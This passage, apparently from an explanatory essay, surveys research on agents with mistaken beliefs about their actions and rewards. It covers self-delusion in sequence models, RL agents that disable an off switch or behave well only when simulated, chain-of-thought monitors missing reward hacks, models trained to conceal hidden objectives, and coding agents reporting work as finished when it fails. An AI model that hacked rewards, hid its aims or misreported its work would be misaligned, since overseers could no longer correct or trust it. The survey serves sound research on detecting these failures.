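Psychologists had two common explanations for why some animals and people do not respond to punishment, and neither fits the 33 rats. The first, called reward dominance, is that they want the reward so much that they accept the punishment. However, the 33 had pressed no more eagerly for food than the other rats before the shocks began, and a stronger desire for food would not make them press the safe lever less. The second is that they do not mind the punishment much, but the 33 stopped pressing during the warning signal as much as the other rats did, so they were just as afraid of the shock. They were mildly reluctant to press either lever, as are rats that receive shocks whatever they do.

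The rats' behaviour did not rule out that they knew which lever caused the shock but could not stop themselves from pressing it. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues point out that this failure of control would have to be specific to that lever, since the rats could hold back during the warning signal.

People can report what they believe, which makes the human experiments more informative. In the 2021 experiment, players who failed to avoid the pirate planet liked winning points slightly less than the others did, the opposite of what reward dominance predicts. Questionnaires on impulsiveness and anxiety did not distinguish the two groups.

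Habit was harder to rule out before the 2025 experiment. Someone acting from habit may not notice what she is doing, or may continue even though she knows it does not serve her goals. Zeng and colleagues found that players in every group accurately reported how they had divided their clicks and called this division the best way to earn points. This is good evidence that they acted on purpose, but it is not conclusive, because they answered right after playing and may have been justifying what they had done.

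These results rule out greed, indifference and habit only as the main causes of behaviour in this game. The researchers accept that distorted values and habits can produce the same behaviour elsewhere, for example in addiction. The exact proportions may also differ in other settings. In 2023 the researchers excluded nearly half of their recruits, who were mostly students, for answering too quickly, too slowly or carelessly.

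### A program that mistakes its guess for knowledge

A sequence model is a program that learns to predict the next item in a series, as a language model predicts the next word. Developers can turn one into an agent by training it on records of an expert at work and then having it do whatever it predicts the expert would do next. In *Shaking the foundations* (2021), Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues explained how such an agent can come to believe something only because it acted as if it were true, a problem they call self-delusion.

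Their simplest example has two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog, and each arrangement is equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. The model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not that the expert knew in advance.

The model predicts perfectly when the expert chooses. It gives each box a 50% chance of being opened, and once the expert opens box 1, it gives a 100% chance that the prize is there, which is always correct. When the model chooses instead and picks box 1 at random, "box 1" becomes the latest entry in the record. The model again gives a 100% chance that the prize is there, but the prize is there only half the time.

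The error comes from using the wrong rule to update beliefs. Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box opened. Bayes' rule gives

P(θ | a) ∝ P(a | θ) × P(θ)

This is called conditioning. It treats the choice of a box as evidence about where the prize is, which is correct when the person who chose knew the answer. The model's own choice was a guess, so it should leave P(a | θ) out:

P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ)

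This is called intervening, and the word "do" marks an action that the agent chose without knowing θ.

| Who opens box 1 | Belief that the prize is in box 1 | How often it is there |
|---|---|---|
| The expert | 100% | 100% |
| The model, conditioning on its choice | 100% | 50% |
| The model, treating its choice as an intervention | 50% | 50% |

The same thing happens with a less reliable expert. If the expert were right 90% of the time, a model that conditioned on its own guess would be 90% sure of finding the prize but would find it only half the time.

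The expert's records cannot show which rule is correct. They would look the same if the prize moved to whichever box somebody opened, in which case the model's prediction of a prize every time would be correct. The model's mistake about its own actions is therefore a no-trace error as long as it has only the expert's records. The mistake leaves a trace once the model opens boxes itself and finds frogs. The problem also disappears if the model has the expert's observations, because its choice of box then provides no further evidence about what the boxes contain.

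### How a loss can increase confidence

A model that sees the results of its actions may still not correct itself. Ortega and colleagues show this with five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows which machine is best plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The model learns this pattern and then plays without knowing which machine is best.

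When the model plays a machine, a payout should multiply the odds that this machine is the best one, compared with any particular other machine, by 0.75/0.25 = 3, and a loss should divide them by 3. But if the model conditions on its own choice, it also multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.1 = 6 every time it plays, because an expert would be six times as likely to play this machine if it were the best. A loss then doubles the odds instead of dividing them by 3.

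| Losses in a row on one machine | Belief that it is the best, conditioning | Belief that it is the best, intervening |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 8% |
| 2 | 50% | 3% |
| 3 | 67% | 1% |

Ortega and colleagues printed three runs of 20 rounds for each method. When the model used conditioning, it settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs. In one of these, it played the same wrong machine 19 times and won only five rounds. When the model used intervening, it ended all three runs playing mostly the best machine.

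Unlike the sycophantic agent that always agrees, this model observes evidence against its belief, but it treats its own choices as stronger evidence for that belief. If it is certain that it has found the best machine, it should predict a 75% win rate, so a 25% win rate would reveal the mistake if the model checked for it.

### Training a model on its own actions

Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy that needs an expert present during training. The model acts, and the expert, who knows the hidden facts, says what he would have done in the same position. Training then moves the model's predictions towards the expert's answer instead of the model's own action, so the model learns that its earlier actions are not evidence about the hidden facts. Recorded demonstrations cannot replace the expert, because they don't show what would have happened after an action the recorded expert did not take.

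*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) proved that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions and their results also removes the delusion. In the paper's example, a stock trader buys before prices rise and sells before they fall. A model that sees only the trades and the profits learns that every trade makes money, so it expects a profit from its own random trades. About half of those trades lose money. If developers add them and their results to the training data, the retrained model no longer expects every trade to succeed, though it still cannot predict the market.

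Retraining works here because the market, not the model, determines whether a trade makes money. Ortega and colleagues warn that a language model trained on its own text will only become more confident in its mistakes if nothing in the data reveals them.

Douglas and colleagues also describe a model that is wrong about its own future actions. In a card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win. If the player starts with a heart, she wins half the time whatever she does next. Any other sequence loses. The model learns from players who choose at random, and its developers then ask it to choose as a winner would.

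Random players win half the time after starting with a heart and a quarter of the time after starting with a diamond, so two-thirds of winners started with a heart. The model therefore starts with a heart two-thirds of the time. This is a mistake, because the model would always win after starting with a diamond. Every winner in its data who started that way then chose two more diamonds, and the model would do the same. It chooses the better opening less often because its choice is based on how often random players win from each opening, rather than how often it would win itself.

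Retraining corrects this too. Each time the developers retrain the model on its own games and ask for a win, they double the odds that it starts with a diamond. The probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9, and the model's win rate rises from 67% towards 100%. Douglas and colleagues found the predicted improvements in small neural networks trained on simple games.

They also suggest that language models can treat their own guesses as evidence in ordinary use. Suppose a model has no information about who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The model then predicts its next words from text that includes the guess. In most human writing, a confident statement about who wrote something is good evidence, so the model may go on to defend the guess as if it had looked it up. Training on human feedback includes the model's own answers, which Douglas and colleagues think may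 be one reason it makes models more capable. Ortega and colleagues expect the problem to be small when the conversation already contains the facts the model needs, and larger otherwise.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) illustrates how strongly one sentence can affect a current model. Researchers interrupted an agent's reasoning about a move on a grid and inserted a sentence saying that it had looked again and that its second choice was correct. If the agent had given its eventual action a probability below 70%, it switched to the suggested action every time. Even when that probability was at least 95%, it switched 62.5% of the time. The researchers wrote the inserted sentences, so the experiment does not show that models are equally persuaded by their own guesses. The agent might also have had good reason to trust a sentence that reported a second look.

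### Agents that must work out what they did

People have some protection against confusing their own actions with outside events. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy to the senses, which can then account for the movement. Ortega and colleagues mention the theory that this is why people cannot tickle themselves. Other researchers doubt that animals have, or need, explicit information about the commands sent to their muscles.

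*Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) tested how well simulated agents can do without a record of their own actions. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which an agent chooses the actions it expects to bring about the states it prefers. Some of the agents kept a record of their actions. The others had to infer their actions by working out which of their possible plans best explained the positions they had passed through.

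In a small T-shaped maze, ten agents with a record and ten without one had to learn what their actions did and reach a goal in one arm. Those with a record reached it almost every time from the 33rd attempt, and those without one reached it every time from the 36th. On a grid of nine squares, the first attempt on which every agent succeeded was the 37th for agents with a record and the 38th for those without. Both groups then became less reliable, and the agents without a record had the worse lapses.

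The task made the inference fairly easy. The agents always knew exactly where they were, and each action had a fixed effect, so an agent that was now one square to the left could conclude that it had moved left. Lacking a record of their actions would probably have hurt their performance more if their view had been blurred or their movements unpredictable. Still, they did well without that record, and the slot-machine player drew the wrong conclusion from its action despite knowing exactly what it had done.

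### Agents whose actions something else changes

An agent can also be wrong about its actions because something changes them before they take effect. A supervisor may override a robot, or a damaged motor may turn a left turn into a right one. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied what standard learning algorithms do in this situation. They add one rule to the usual Markov decision process:

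P_A(a | π, s)

In what Langlois and Everitt call a modified-action Markov decision process, the action that happens can differ from the one the agent chooses. The process specifies the probability that action a happens in state s when the agent's policy is π. Normally this probability equals π(a | s), the probability that the agent chooses a. Here it can depend on the whole policy, so the process can also describe a supervisor who checks what the agent would do in other states.

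In one test, an agent on a grid can reach its goal by a route that passes a bottle of whisky. Drinking it earns a small reward, but afterwards random moves often replace the ones the agent chooses. Suppose the whisky is worth 5 and the goal 50, and that a sober agent always reaches the goal but a drunk one reaches it only half the time. Drinking then earns 5 + 25 = 30 on average, while staying sober earns 50.

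Q-learning overestimates the value of drinking. It estimates the long-run reward of an action by adding the immediate reward to the value of the best action available next. The algorithm records the moves that actually happen, so it learns correctly what each move does. But it also assumes that the agent will be able to carry out the best move at every later step, so it values drinking at 5 + 50 = 55. The agent drinks every time and gets 30 on average. Q-learning never corrects the estimate because it never compares it with the total reward the agent receives.

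Langlois and Everitt compared Q-learning with three other algorithms, two of which are versions of Sarsa. Sarsa estimates an action's value using one particular next action instead of the best one. They also ran a test in which a supervisor could stop the agent unless the agent first disabled its off switch.

| Algorithm | What it assumes about the next action | Drinks the whisky | Disables the off switch |
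|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best available action will happen | Yes | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | An action drawn from the agent's own policy will happen | Yes | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | Nothing: it uses the action that did happen | No | Yes |
| Evolution strategies | Nothing: it tries whole policies and compares their total rewards | No | Yes |

Q-learning and virtual Sarsa provably learn the policy that would be best if nothing ever changed the agent's actions, provided that every action continues to be executed in every state during training. Empirical Sarsa accounts for changes to later actions but not to the current one, and in some environments it has no stable solution. Evolution strategies respond to every kind of change because they evaluate a policy only by the reward it produces.

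An algorithm that registers these changes is not always safer. In another test, an agent chose whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality, but 10% of the time it was randomly sent to the other one. Completing the task as intended earned 0 points in the simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earned 1 point more in either place. Before the agent acted in reality, a supervisor simulated its policy. If the simulated agent exploited the flaw, the supervisor stopped the real agent, which then lost 3 points.

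| Policy | Where it chooses to work | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, but the supervisor stops it | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, but the supervisor stops it | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |
| Honest policy, for comparison | Reality | Completes the task | Completes the task | 1.8 |

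Evolution strategies got the most reward by behaving well in the simulation and exploiting the reward's flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents with the lowest reward may be the most desirable, because the supervisor can see from their failed attempts that the reward has a flaw. An agent's mistaken belief that nobody will interfere with its actions can therefore make it easier to control, although the same mistake makes it drink the whisky.

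*Discovering Agents* (2022) later used the same situation when describing agents with causal graphs. It places the overridden action between the agent's decision and the next state, and an arrow shows that the agent's policy may depend on how the overriding works. An agent that ignores this information will generally get less reward than it could.

Designers can sometimes choose which changes to its actions an agent learns about. If they record the move the agent chose instead of the move that happened, a Q-learning agent learns the effects of whisky as part of how the world works and avoids the bottle. When a supervisor uses the off switch, they could still record the move that happened, so that the agent has no reason to disable the switch. This works only if the change depends only on the current state and what the agent chose to do there. It would not work for the supervisor who simulates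 the agent, because that supervisor's decision depends on what the agent would do in other states.

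## Language models asked about the reward they were trained on

Players in the pirate game could tell researchers which planet they blamed for the attacks. Language models can answer questions too, so a developer who suspects a faulty reward could ask a model what its training rewarded. If the model does not mention the fault, there are three possible explanations:

- It has no representation of the fault. Training changed its behaviour, but nothing inside it stands for a fact such as "long answers score better".
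- It has a representation but does not report it, either because it cannot put the information into words or because training taught it to hide it.
- It would report the fault, but nobody has asked in the right way.

Better questions help only with the last of these. If a model cannot or will not report what it represents, researchers can examine its internal workings or train it to report. If it has no representation of the reward, they have to compare its outputs with the rewards those outputs received.

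### Pairs of models with true and faulty rewards

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) tested whether this reasoning reveals a faulty reward. For each of three tasks, they trained two copies of the same model on the same prompts, a control copy with the true reward and another with a faulty one.

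| Task | True reward | Faulty reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a request within a stated word limit | 1 for staying within the limit | 1 for exceeding it |
| Divide one point between two answers, one by Gemini and one by Claude, that people liked equally | Highest for an even split | Highest for 0.9 to Gemini and 0.1 to Claude |
| Solve a programming problem that has ten tests | 1 for passing all ten | 1 for passing at least one but not all |

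The faults are modelled on known problems with rewards that favour long answers, biased preference data and incomplete tests, but they are more extreme than most real faults. For example, an incomplete set of tests would normally reward correct programs along with some incorrect ones, but the reward modelled on this problem gives correct programs nothing.

Yan and Hewitt count an output as a hack if it scores higher under the faulty reward than under the true one. In the judging task, for example, an output is a hack if it gives Gemini more than 0.7. They used three open models, gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 Nano, and repeated each training run three times.

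Another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, served as the monitor. It read the task's stated aim, the prompt and the chain of thought, but not the final answer, and judged whether the model was pursuing the stated aim or something else. One of the two measures of its success was

score = (share of the faulty-reward copy's outputs flagged) × (share of the control's outputs not flagged)

A perfect monitor scores 1, one that never flags anything scores 0, and one that tosses a coin scores 0.25.

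### What the written reasoning revealed

By the end of training, the copies with faulty rewards hacked in 87% of their outputs on average, compared with 5% for the controls. The controls' hacks all came from programming, where an honest attempt sometimes passes only some of the tests. The monitor flagged 18% of the faulty-reward copies' hacks. The table averages the results over the three models, and its last column shows the effect of a remedy that Yan and Hewitt developed.

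| Task | Hack rate, control | Hack rate, faulty reward | Monitor's score | Monitor's score with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word limit | 0% | 100% | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Judging | 0% | 98% | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Programming | 14% | 62% | 0.17 | 0.82 |
| Average | 5% | 87% | 0.17 | 0.59 |

The monitor's score stayed low throughout training while the hack rate climbed. It averaged 0.17, below the 0.25 for a monitor that flags by coin toss, but this is partly because the measure heavily penalises a monitor that seldom flags anything. The monitor's main error was missing hacks. On the other measure, which measures whether the monitor flags the hacks themselves and not honest outputs, it averaged 0.13.

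In the word-limit task, the models mostly reasoned about staying within the limit, then wrote answers up to three times that length. In the judging task, they rarely mentioned who had written each answer. In programming, the monitor did well when the reasoning included a draft it could check, but in some runs the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code". An older monitor, GPT-4.1 mini, scored only 0.05 on average. The stronger monitor did better in the word-limit and programming tasks but barely better in judging, where the reasoning contained little evidence it could use.

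The reasoning could still contain information that the monitor missed. Yan and Hewitt had set the word limit so that the models would rarely exceed it before training. When they gave the original models reasoning from copies trained to exceed the limit, the original models exceeded it between 85% and 93% of the time. The reasoning often listed many topics to cover, which leads to a long answer even when the reasoning also includes a plan to be brief.

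Nobody asked these models about their reward. The experiment shows that models may not mention a fault unprompted, but these models might have described it if asked directly.

### Training a model to state its reward

Yan and Hewitt's remedy, reward description training, does not require developers to know what the fault is. It has four steps:

1. During an ordinary training run, the developers save the model's answers to 50 extra questions every ten steps, along with the rewards.
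2. Another language model reads answers to the five questions whose rewards varied most and writes eight guesses about what the reward favours.
3. The developers put each guess into the original model's prompt and keep the one that raises its reward most.
4. They start training again from the original model. Half of its attempts at each question have the description in the prompt, but the training treats every attempt as if the description had been absent. The model therefore learns to bring up the description without a prompt.

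Only half of the attempts include the description because, when all of them did, nearly all the reasoning mentioned the reward. That left too few examples without a mention for the model to learn that mentioning the reward helps.

With this training, the monitor caught 85% of hacks instead of 18%. The models' reasoning now included statements such as "We need to produce buggy solution". The average on the stricter measure rose from 0.13 to 0.37. The models still hacked 79% of the time, so the method mainly made the fault visible. Behaviour changed most in gpt-oss-120b's answers to the word-limit task, where the hack rate fell from 100% to 45%.

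The trained model learned to repeat a description written by a separate model that had compared outputs with rewards, so the improvement is not evidence of introspection. The description can also be wrong. In the programming task, the control copies received a reward that simply ran the tests. This reward was described in one case as favouring familiar-looking solutions and possibly rejecting valid unusual ones, so a developer who trusted the description would have looked for a fault that did not exist.

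### Models that describe what training taught them

Other researchers have asked models directly. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues further trained models on examples of a behaviour, without describing it or training the models to describe themselves. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), one model trained on insecure code could state "The code I write is insecure". *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) studied models that became broadly harmful after narrow training. These models rated themselves as more harmful than before, and the rating fell after further training corrected the models.

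A model can also learn to act on information before it can report it. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained models to choose products for 100 fictional characters. Each character had hidden weights on five attributes. Gregor Samsa might care a lot about a washing machine's noise and little about its price. The models saw only which choice was correct. The researchers then asked them to state the weights as numbers in a separate conversation.

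| Stage of training | Correlation of the weights behind the model's choices with the true weights | Correlation of the weights it reported with those behind its choices |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Later | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The reports improved although nobody trained the model to make them. The earlier version already had the information, since it used it to choose, and it had not been trained to hide anything. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and Atkinson and colleagues think the information was at first in the wrong ones. The later version depended on changes five or six layers earlier than the first version did. A smaller model that had failed to report its weights did much better when the researchers let training change only the first 10 to 20 of its 40 layers. This fits the idea that a model can describe what it has learned only if the information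 is available before the processing it already uses to describe things begins.

Model size also mattered. All the Qwen3 models tested learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to report the new preferences when training could change every layer. In two of the smaller models, reports ended up negatively correlated with choices.

Models are much worse at describing ordinary tendencies that nobody deliberately trained in. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models how often they would do things such as give in to a user's pushback or hack a reward, then measured how often they did. Across nine tests, the correlation between a model's predictions and its behaviour in different situations was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the model could read the exact test questions, but asking the same thing about "capable AI agents in general" gave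 0.28. The recent models in the study, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were not detectably better at describing themselves.

On reward hacking, a model's actual behaviour correlated at 0.02 with its description of itself, 0.25 with its description of AI agents in general, and 0.89 with the average behaviour of other models. The models' hacking was therefore largely similar, but their answers missed even this shared pattern. Models also gave rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

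The two sets of results may be compatible. Betley's and Atkinson's models had learned a specific new behaviour and were asked about it, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked how existing tendencies varied between situations. A model might find it easier to report the effect of a faulty reward that makes it write insecure code everywhere than of one that makes it cheat only on certain kinds of test.

### Interviewing a model that hides its objective

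To test what investigators can learn from a model that conceals its aim, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained one to exploit the biases of reward models and hide that it was doing so, then had four teams investigate it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a public version from Llama 3.3 70B. They first trained it on invented documents that described 52 biases in reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes or for unnecessary decimal places, then rewarded answers that exploited some of them. The model also began to exploit biases left out of this second stage, so it had learned something more general than the specific behaviors that were rewarded.

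At this point the model confessed readily. When an interviewer asked about an odd remark in one of its answers, it attributed the remark to biases in the reward models used to train it. The researchers then trained it not to make such confessions, and its confession rate fell almost to zero, even when the interviewer already knew the secret.

Indirect questioning also stopped working. Marks and colleagues had extracted information about the biases from their own model in 1.2% of samples by having it write the user's next message, and in 11.4% by having it complete a third-person description of a strangely behaving assistant. In the replica, both rates were close to zero after the training in concealment.

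The model's internal activity still contained evidence of the objective. Sheshadri and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity down into simpler features, and found a feature that was active both when the model exploited a bias and when it read the documents about biases. But the feature also responded to chemistry and technology, and the researchers do not know whether finding it would have led an investigator to the objective.

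In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared methods for uncovering hidden behaviours in 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 such behaviours and not to confess it. An AI investigator could make ten guesses about each model. With ordinary conversation alone, it identified 35.5% of the behaviours, partly because some, such as flattery, showed up in normal answers. Its best tool, which had the model continue many pieces of raw text, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examined or altered the model's internal activity helped with some models but did worse overall, and one meant to make models more honest reduced success to 22.3%.

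Models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it were easier to expose than those that had learned it from examples. Real faults may be closer to the harder case, because a model trained on a reward learns from scored examples, without a written account of the reward's biases. However, most faulty rewards do not also train the model to conceal those biases.

Researchers can train models to be more forthcoming. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, made hundreds of copies of a model, each with a known behaviour, and trained one small set of additional weights that made every copy describe its own behaviour. They then added the weights to the replica of Marks and colleagues' model. Without them, the replica reported 2 of its 52 biases in answer to 100 general questions. With them, it reported 16, but it never reported trying to score well with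 reward models, which was the common cause of the biases.

The added weights also produced many false reports, often of behaviours from their own training. They worked less well on behaviours already present in the original model. The model described two such behaviours in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when the researchers introduced the same behaviours later. A fault from a model's original training may therefore be harder to uncover than one from later adjustments.

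### Rewarding honest admissions

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer was correct. They tested it on longer tasks with secret instructions, such as tutoring a student while trying to obtain their email address. The ordinary model always denied having a secret objective, while the trained model almost always admitted it. The trained model scored 0.98 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both missed objectives and false admissions, and the ordinary model scored 0. But the secret objective was in the model's prompt, so the model did not need to discover anything about its training.

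OpenAI has tried training a model to write a "confession" after its answer. The confession is rewarded only for honesty, and its reward does not affect the reward for the answer. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a test in which a model had to write sentences of exact lengths, and a weak judge that was bad at counting scored both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to fool the judge by writing "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words. As training continued, the judge became worse at spotting bad answers, while the accuracy of the confessions approached 100%. Barak and colleagues argue that admitting a specific failure is easier than inventing a convincing lie, and that the admission is easier for a judge to verify.

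A confession starts with a list of objectives that a good answer should have met. Confessions work well when the model knows that it broke an instruction, but the researchers found that they fail more often when the model broke one out of confusion. The second case is more relevant to an agent with a false belief about its reward. The researchers also warn that a model may answer honestly about every listed objective and still miss a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

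### Changing a model's internal state and asking about it

A model can describe its own behaviour correctly without consulting its own workings, since it might be making a good guess about AI systems. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) therefore inserted a known pattern of activity into the model, such as one associated with text in capitals, and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The best models in the study, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (both from 2025), detected and named the inserted concept only about 20% of the time, sometimes before they had written anything from which they could have inferred it.

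*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) offers a simpler explanation for such successes, which is that the models may have detected only that something was odd. The study added trials in which an unusual prompt, with no tampering, pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported tampering in these trials too.

A model can also fail to report information it contains. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered a model's activity while it read one of nine sentences and asked the model which sentence it was. They also trained a probe, a simple program, to read the answer directly from the model's activity.

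| Stage of the model's training | Probe correct | Model correct |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 98.3% | 11.1%, the same as guessing |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

So a wrong answer early in training did not mean that the model lacked the information. Success also depended heavily on details such as which layer the researchers altered. When they altered the finished model's activity at a later layer, it was right only 37.7% of the time. A successful probe is also weak evidence that the model has learned something, because a probe did better than chance even on an untrained network with random weights.

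*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found a wider gap between a model's internal state and what the model reports. The paper induced a "pain state" that changed the model's behaviour and that a probe could detect. The model could learn to name the state without error, but when simply asked, it almost never reported the state more often than in control trials.

These experiments all tested a temporary state that researchers had just created. A model stores what it learned from its reward in its weights, and that information may not be active when someone asks about it. A model could therefore pass every such test and still be unable to describe its training.

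### Why an accurate report does not show that the reward was wrong

Suppose a model has perfect insight into its training and reports that answers of more than 909 words scored higher. Whether the reward was faulty depends on whether its developers wanted short answers or long ones. With the same prompts and rewards, training would produce the same model in either case, and it would give the same report. As in the mirror-world proof, the two cases differ only in what the developers wanted, which the model never observed.

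Yan and Hewitt trained models with and without the word limit in the prompt. When the prompt states the limit, the model has enough information to recognize that its reward conflicts with the request, so its failure to mention the conflict is an unused-evidence error. The copies trained without the limit in the prompt exceeded it 89% of the time, and the monitor's average score fell from 0.32 to 0.23. Only the researchers knew the exact limit, and these copies had no evidence of the error in their data, so they could at most have reported that long answers scored well.

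An accurate description can even make a correct reward look faulty. In the judging task, the true reward favoured an even split, and reward description training taught the control copies to say that they should aim for a tie regardless of quality. The monitor, which had been told only that the model was supposed to judge fairly, flagged many of them. Always declaring a tie was right for these pairs because people had rated the two answers in each pair as equally good, though it would be a bad way to judge most answers. Neither the model nor the monitor had information about those ratings.

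Models have some standards that come from outside the reward. For example, a model that calls its code insecure is relying on what people have written about security. But a model can have a suitable standard and still act against it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that models which cheated on its tests showed awareness that users did not want this, and rejected cheating when asked.

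In other cases, the researchers supplied the standard by which the model judged its reward. Before it was trained to conceal its biases, the replica that Sheshadri and colleagues built said that they did not reflect what people really prefer, and cited a University of Oxford study that came from the invented documents in its training. Without those documents, the model might have learned to put chocolate in recipes and reported the habit accurately, but had no reason to think that the reward was mistaken.

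General knowledge is least useful when the developers want something unusual or when the fault seems reasonable to most people, such as the health-care algorithm's use of cost as a stand-in for illness.

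## Coding agents that check their own work

A language model may be unable to describe what its training rewarded, but a model that writes software can at least run it and observe the result. Developers now give whole tasks to coding agents, which read a request, edit a project's files, run the code and report when they have finished. Much of an agent's evidence comes from tests, short programs that run the code on an example and compare the result with an expected value. The agent often writes these tests itself and stops when they pass. The tests then serve as its represented reward, and they can be wrong in the same way as the code.

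### One misreading in both the code and the test

Suppose a car park needs a function that calculates fees. The request reads: "The first hour is free. Each further hour, or part of an hour, costs $3." A stay of two and a half hours should cost $6, because the driver pays for an hour and a half, rounded up to two hours. An agent misreads the request and thinks that only stays of up to an hour are free, while longer stays pay for every hour. It writes this function and two tests:

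```
def fee(hours):
    if hours <= 1:
        return 0
    return 3 * math.ceil(hours)   # ceil rounds up

assert fee(0.5) == 0
assert fee(2.5) == 9
```

Both tests pass. They would catch a typo such as 2 instead of 3, but not the misreading, because the agent used the same misreading to work out the expected $9. A correct function would return $6 and fail the second test.

This is an unused-evidence error, since the request rules out $9. A vaguer request could produce a no-trace error. "The first hour is free, then $3 an hour" does not specify whether an extra half hour costs $1.50 or $3. The agent would have to ask, because no test it writes could settle the question.

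### Twenty requests in a row

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured what happens when agents miss mistakes and nobody else checks their work. Their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, has 280 chains of 20 requests each, drawn from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. A language model wrote each request from the tests the project's developers had added at that point, and models from three families had to agree that the request was specific enough.

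The agent sees each request but not the developers' hidden tests. It starts each request in a new conversation, working from the code it left after the previous request, and nobody tells it whether that code passed. A chain of requests is complete if the final code passes all the hidden tests.

Ten models attempted every chain eight times. They completed 51% of chains on average, from 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% for Claude Opus 5.5. When they attempted requests one at a time, they completed about 95% of them.

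Much of this drop comes from repeating a small risk over many requests. An agent with an independent 5% risk of failure at each request would get through 20 requests without a failure 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time. The models did so in 39% of attempts, and in another 12% they made a mistake but the final code still passed. The headline figures are therefore not evidence that an undetected mistake makes later work worse. Cuadron and Gupta tested that in separate experiments.

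### Separating agent-written code from unverified code

In an ordinary chain, an agent builds on unverified code that an agent wrote. Either the authorship or the lack of verification could explain a later failure, so Cuadron and Gupta varied them separately.

Each model received the same request on two versions of a project, to test whether it mattered who had written the existing code. The developers had written one version, and the model had written the other, retrying each earlier request until its code passed the hidden tests. Across eleven models, success on the next request was on average only 1 percentage point lower on the agent-written code. For each model, the comparison leaves out between 40 and 64 of the 140 projects because the model never produced a verified version of them. The comparison may therefore miss the worst agent-written code.

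To test verification, they started from code in which the agent had just reported a request as complete although the hidden tests failed. They counted only failures of the next request's own tests, so the earlier mistake could not count twice. Across five models, the failure rate was about 18 percentage points higher than after a request that had passed.

Requests that follow a missed mistake might be harder, so Cuadron and Gupta reran the same requests for three of the models, starting from the developers' code. The table gives failure rates on the next request.

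| Starting code | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's code after a request that passed | 3.8% | 4.3% | 9.6% |
| Agent's code after a missed mistake | 21.8% | 28.5% | 25.0% |
| Developers' code, same requests as in the row above | 13.1% | 13.5% | 5.6% |

The effect of the faulty code is the difference between the last two rows, which was 9, 15 and 19 points. For Fable 5, harder requests account for about half of the original increase, and the remaining 9 points could be due to chance. For Kimi K3, the faulty code accounts for the whole increase.

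### What the agents' tests and reviews missed

The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions, but submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests for their request almost as often as submissions overall (8.3% compared with 8.6%).

In one case, GPT-5.6 was working on cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs. Request 8 was to add three decorators, labels that a programmer places above a function, and each had to turn the function into a command. Request 9, which began a new conversation, was to let programmers combine the three on a single function. GPT-5.6 saw that the latest change to the project had introduced the decorators and concluded, "There was no earlier decorator contract to preserve". That change was its own work on request 8. GPT-5.6 rewrote two of the decorators so that they no longer created a command when used alone, tested the combination,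 saw all 41 application tests pass and reported that it had finished. Two hidden tests from request 8 then failed.

Tests can also reject correct code, as the $9 test does. When four models wrote tests from the requests alone, the developers' correct code passed only 30% to 56% of their test suites.

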